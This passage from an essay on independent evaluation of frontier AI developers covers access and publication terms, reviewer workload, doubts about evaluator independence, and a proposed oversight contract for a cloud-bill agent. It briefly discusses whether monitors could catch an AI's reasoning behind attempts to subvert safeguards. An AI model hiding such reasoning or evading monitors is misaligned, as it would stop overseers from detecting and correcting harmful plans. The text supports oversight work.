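OpenAI's terms are less suited to this. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is whether overseers could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards, which is close to asking whether a harmful plan would be visible. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would obstruct a depth check based on interviews, although Apollo may disclose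 publicly that OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another obstacle. Transluce's staff can read raw chains of thought and test at least one internal-only model, but they can't publish results about such models. If they found that an internal prototype had broken a promise, they could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals might never find out. A conditional promise that covers prototypes would therefore need different terms.

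A single evaluator could check several rivals without passing designs between them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Such reviews take a lot of work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. Two reviews a year at each of five developers would take

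$$5 \times 2 \times 2.5 \times 11 = 275 \text{ person-weeks}$$

or about six full-time people, if a review of plans took as much work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious for a commitment that is meant to be binding. Developers could partly answer it by agreeing that ending an evaluator's access counts as breaking the commitment. To address doubts about evaluators, Cotra proposes publishing as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge their work.

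### A specification for the cloud-bill agent

The company could put these terms in its contract:

1. **Subgoals.** Before the agent shuts down a server, deletes data or changes anyone's access, it writes its subgoal and assumptions. For a shutdown, it also links to the owner's agreement. It then deletes its latent state and continues from the text.
2. **Messages.** Agents communicate and store memories only in text.
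3. **Records.** The developer keeps every version of the plan, the reasoning, the messages and the tool calls for two years, and sends the company a fingerprint each day. After an incident, an independent investigator can read them.
4. **Training.** The developer gives an evaluator a list of every reward that depends on the reasoning text, including its length.
5. **Depth.** The developer reports the model's depth as a multiple of a named open model's. If a new version is more than twice as deep as the current one, an evaluator tests it before the company has to accept it.
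6. **Monitorability.** A new version must score at least 0.8 on every agreed test, using the monitor that will watch it in service. If it fails, the company keeps the old version.

The company can check the first term itself by running the agent on fake servers, and it can use the fingerprints to check that nobody has changed the records. It would depend on an evaluator with access to the developer to check most of the other terms. A single customer is unlikely to get that access alone, but many customers could ask for the same terms and rely on one evaluator's report.
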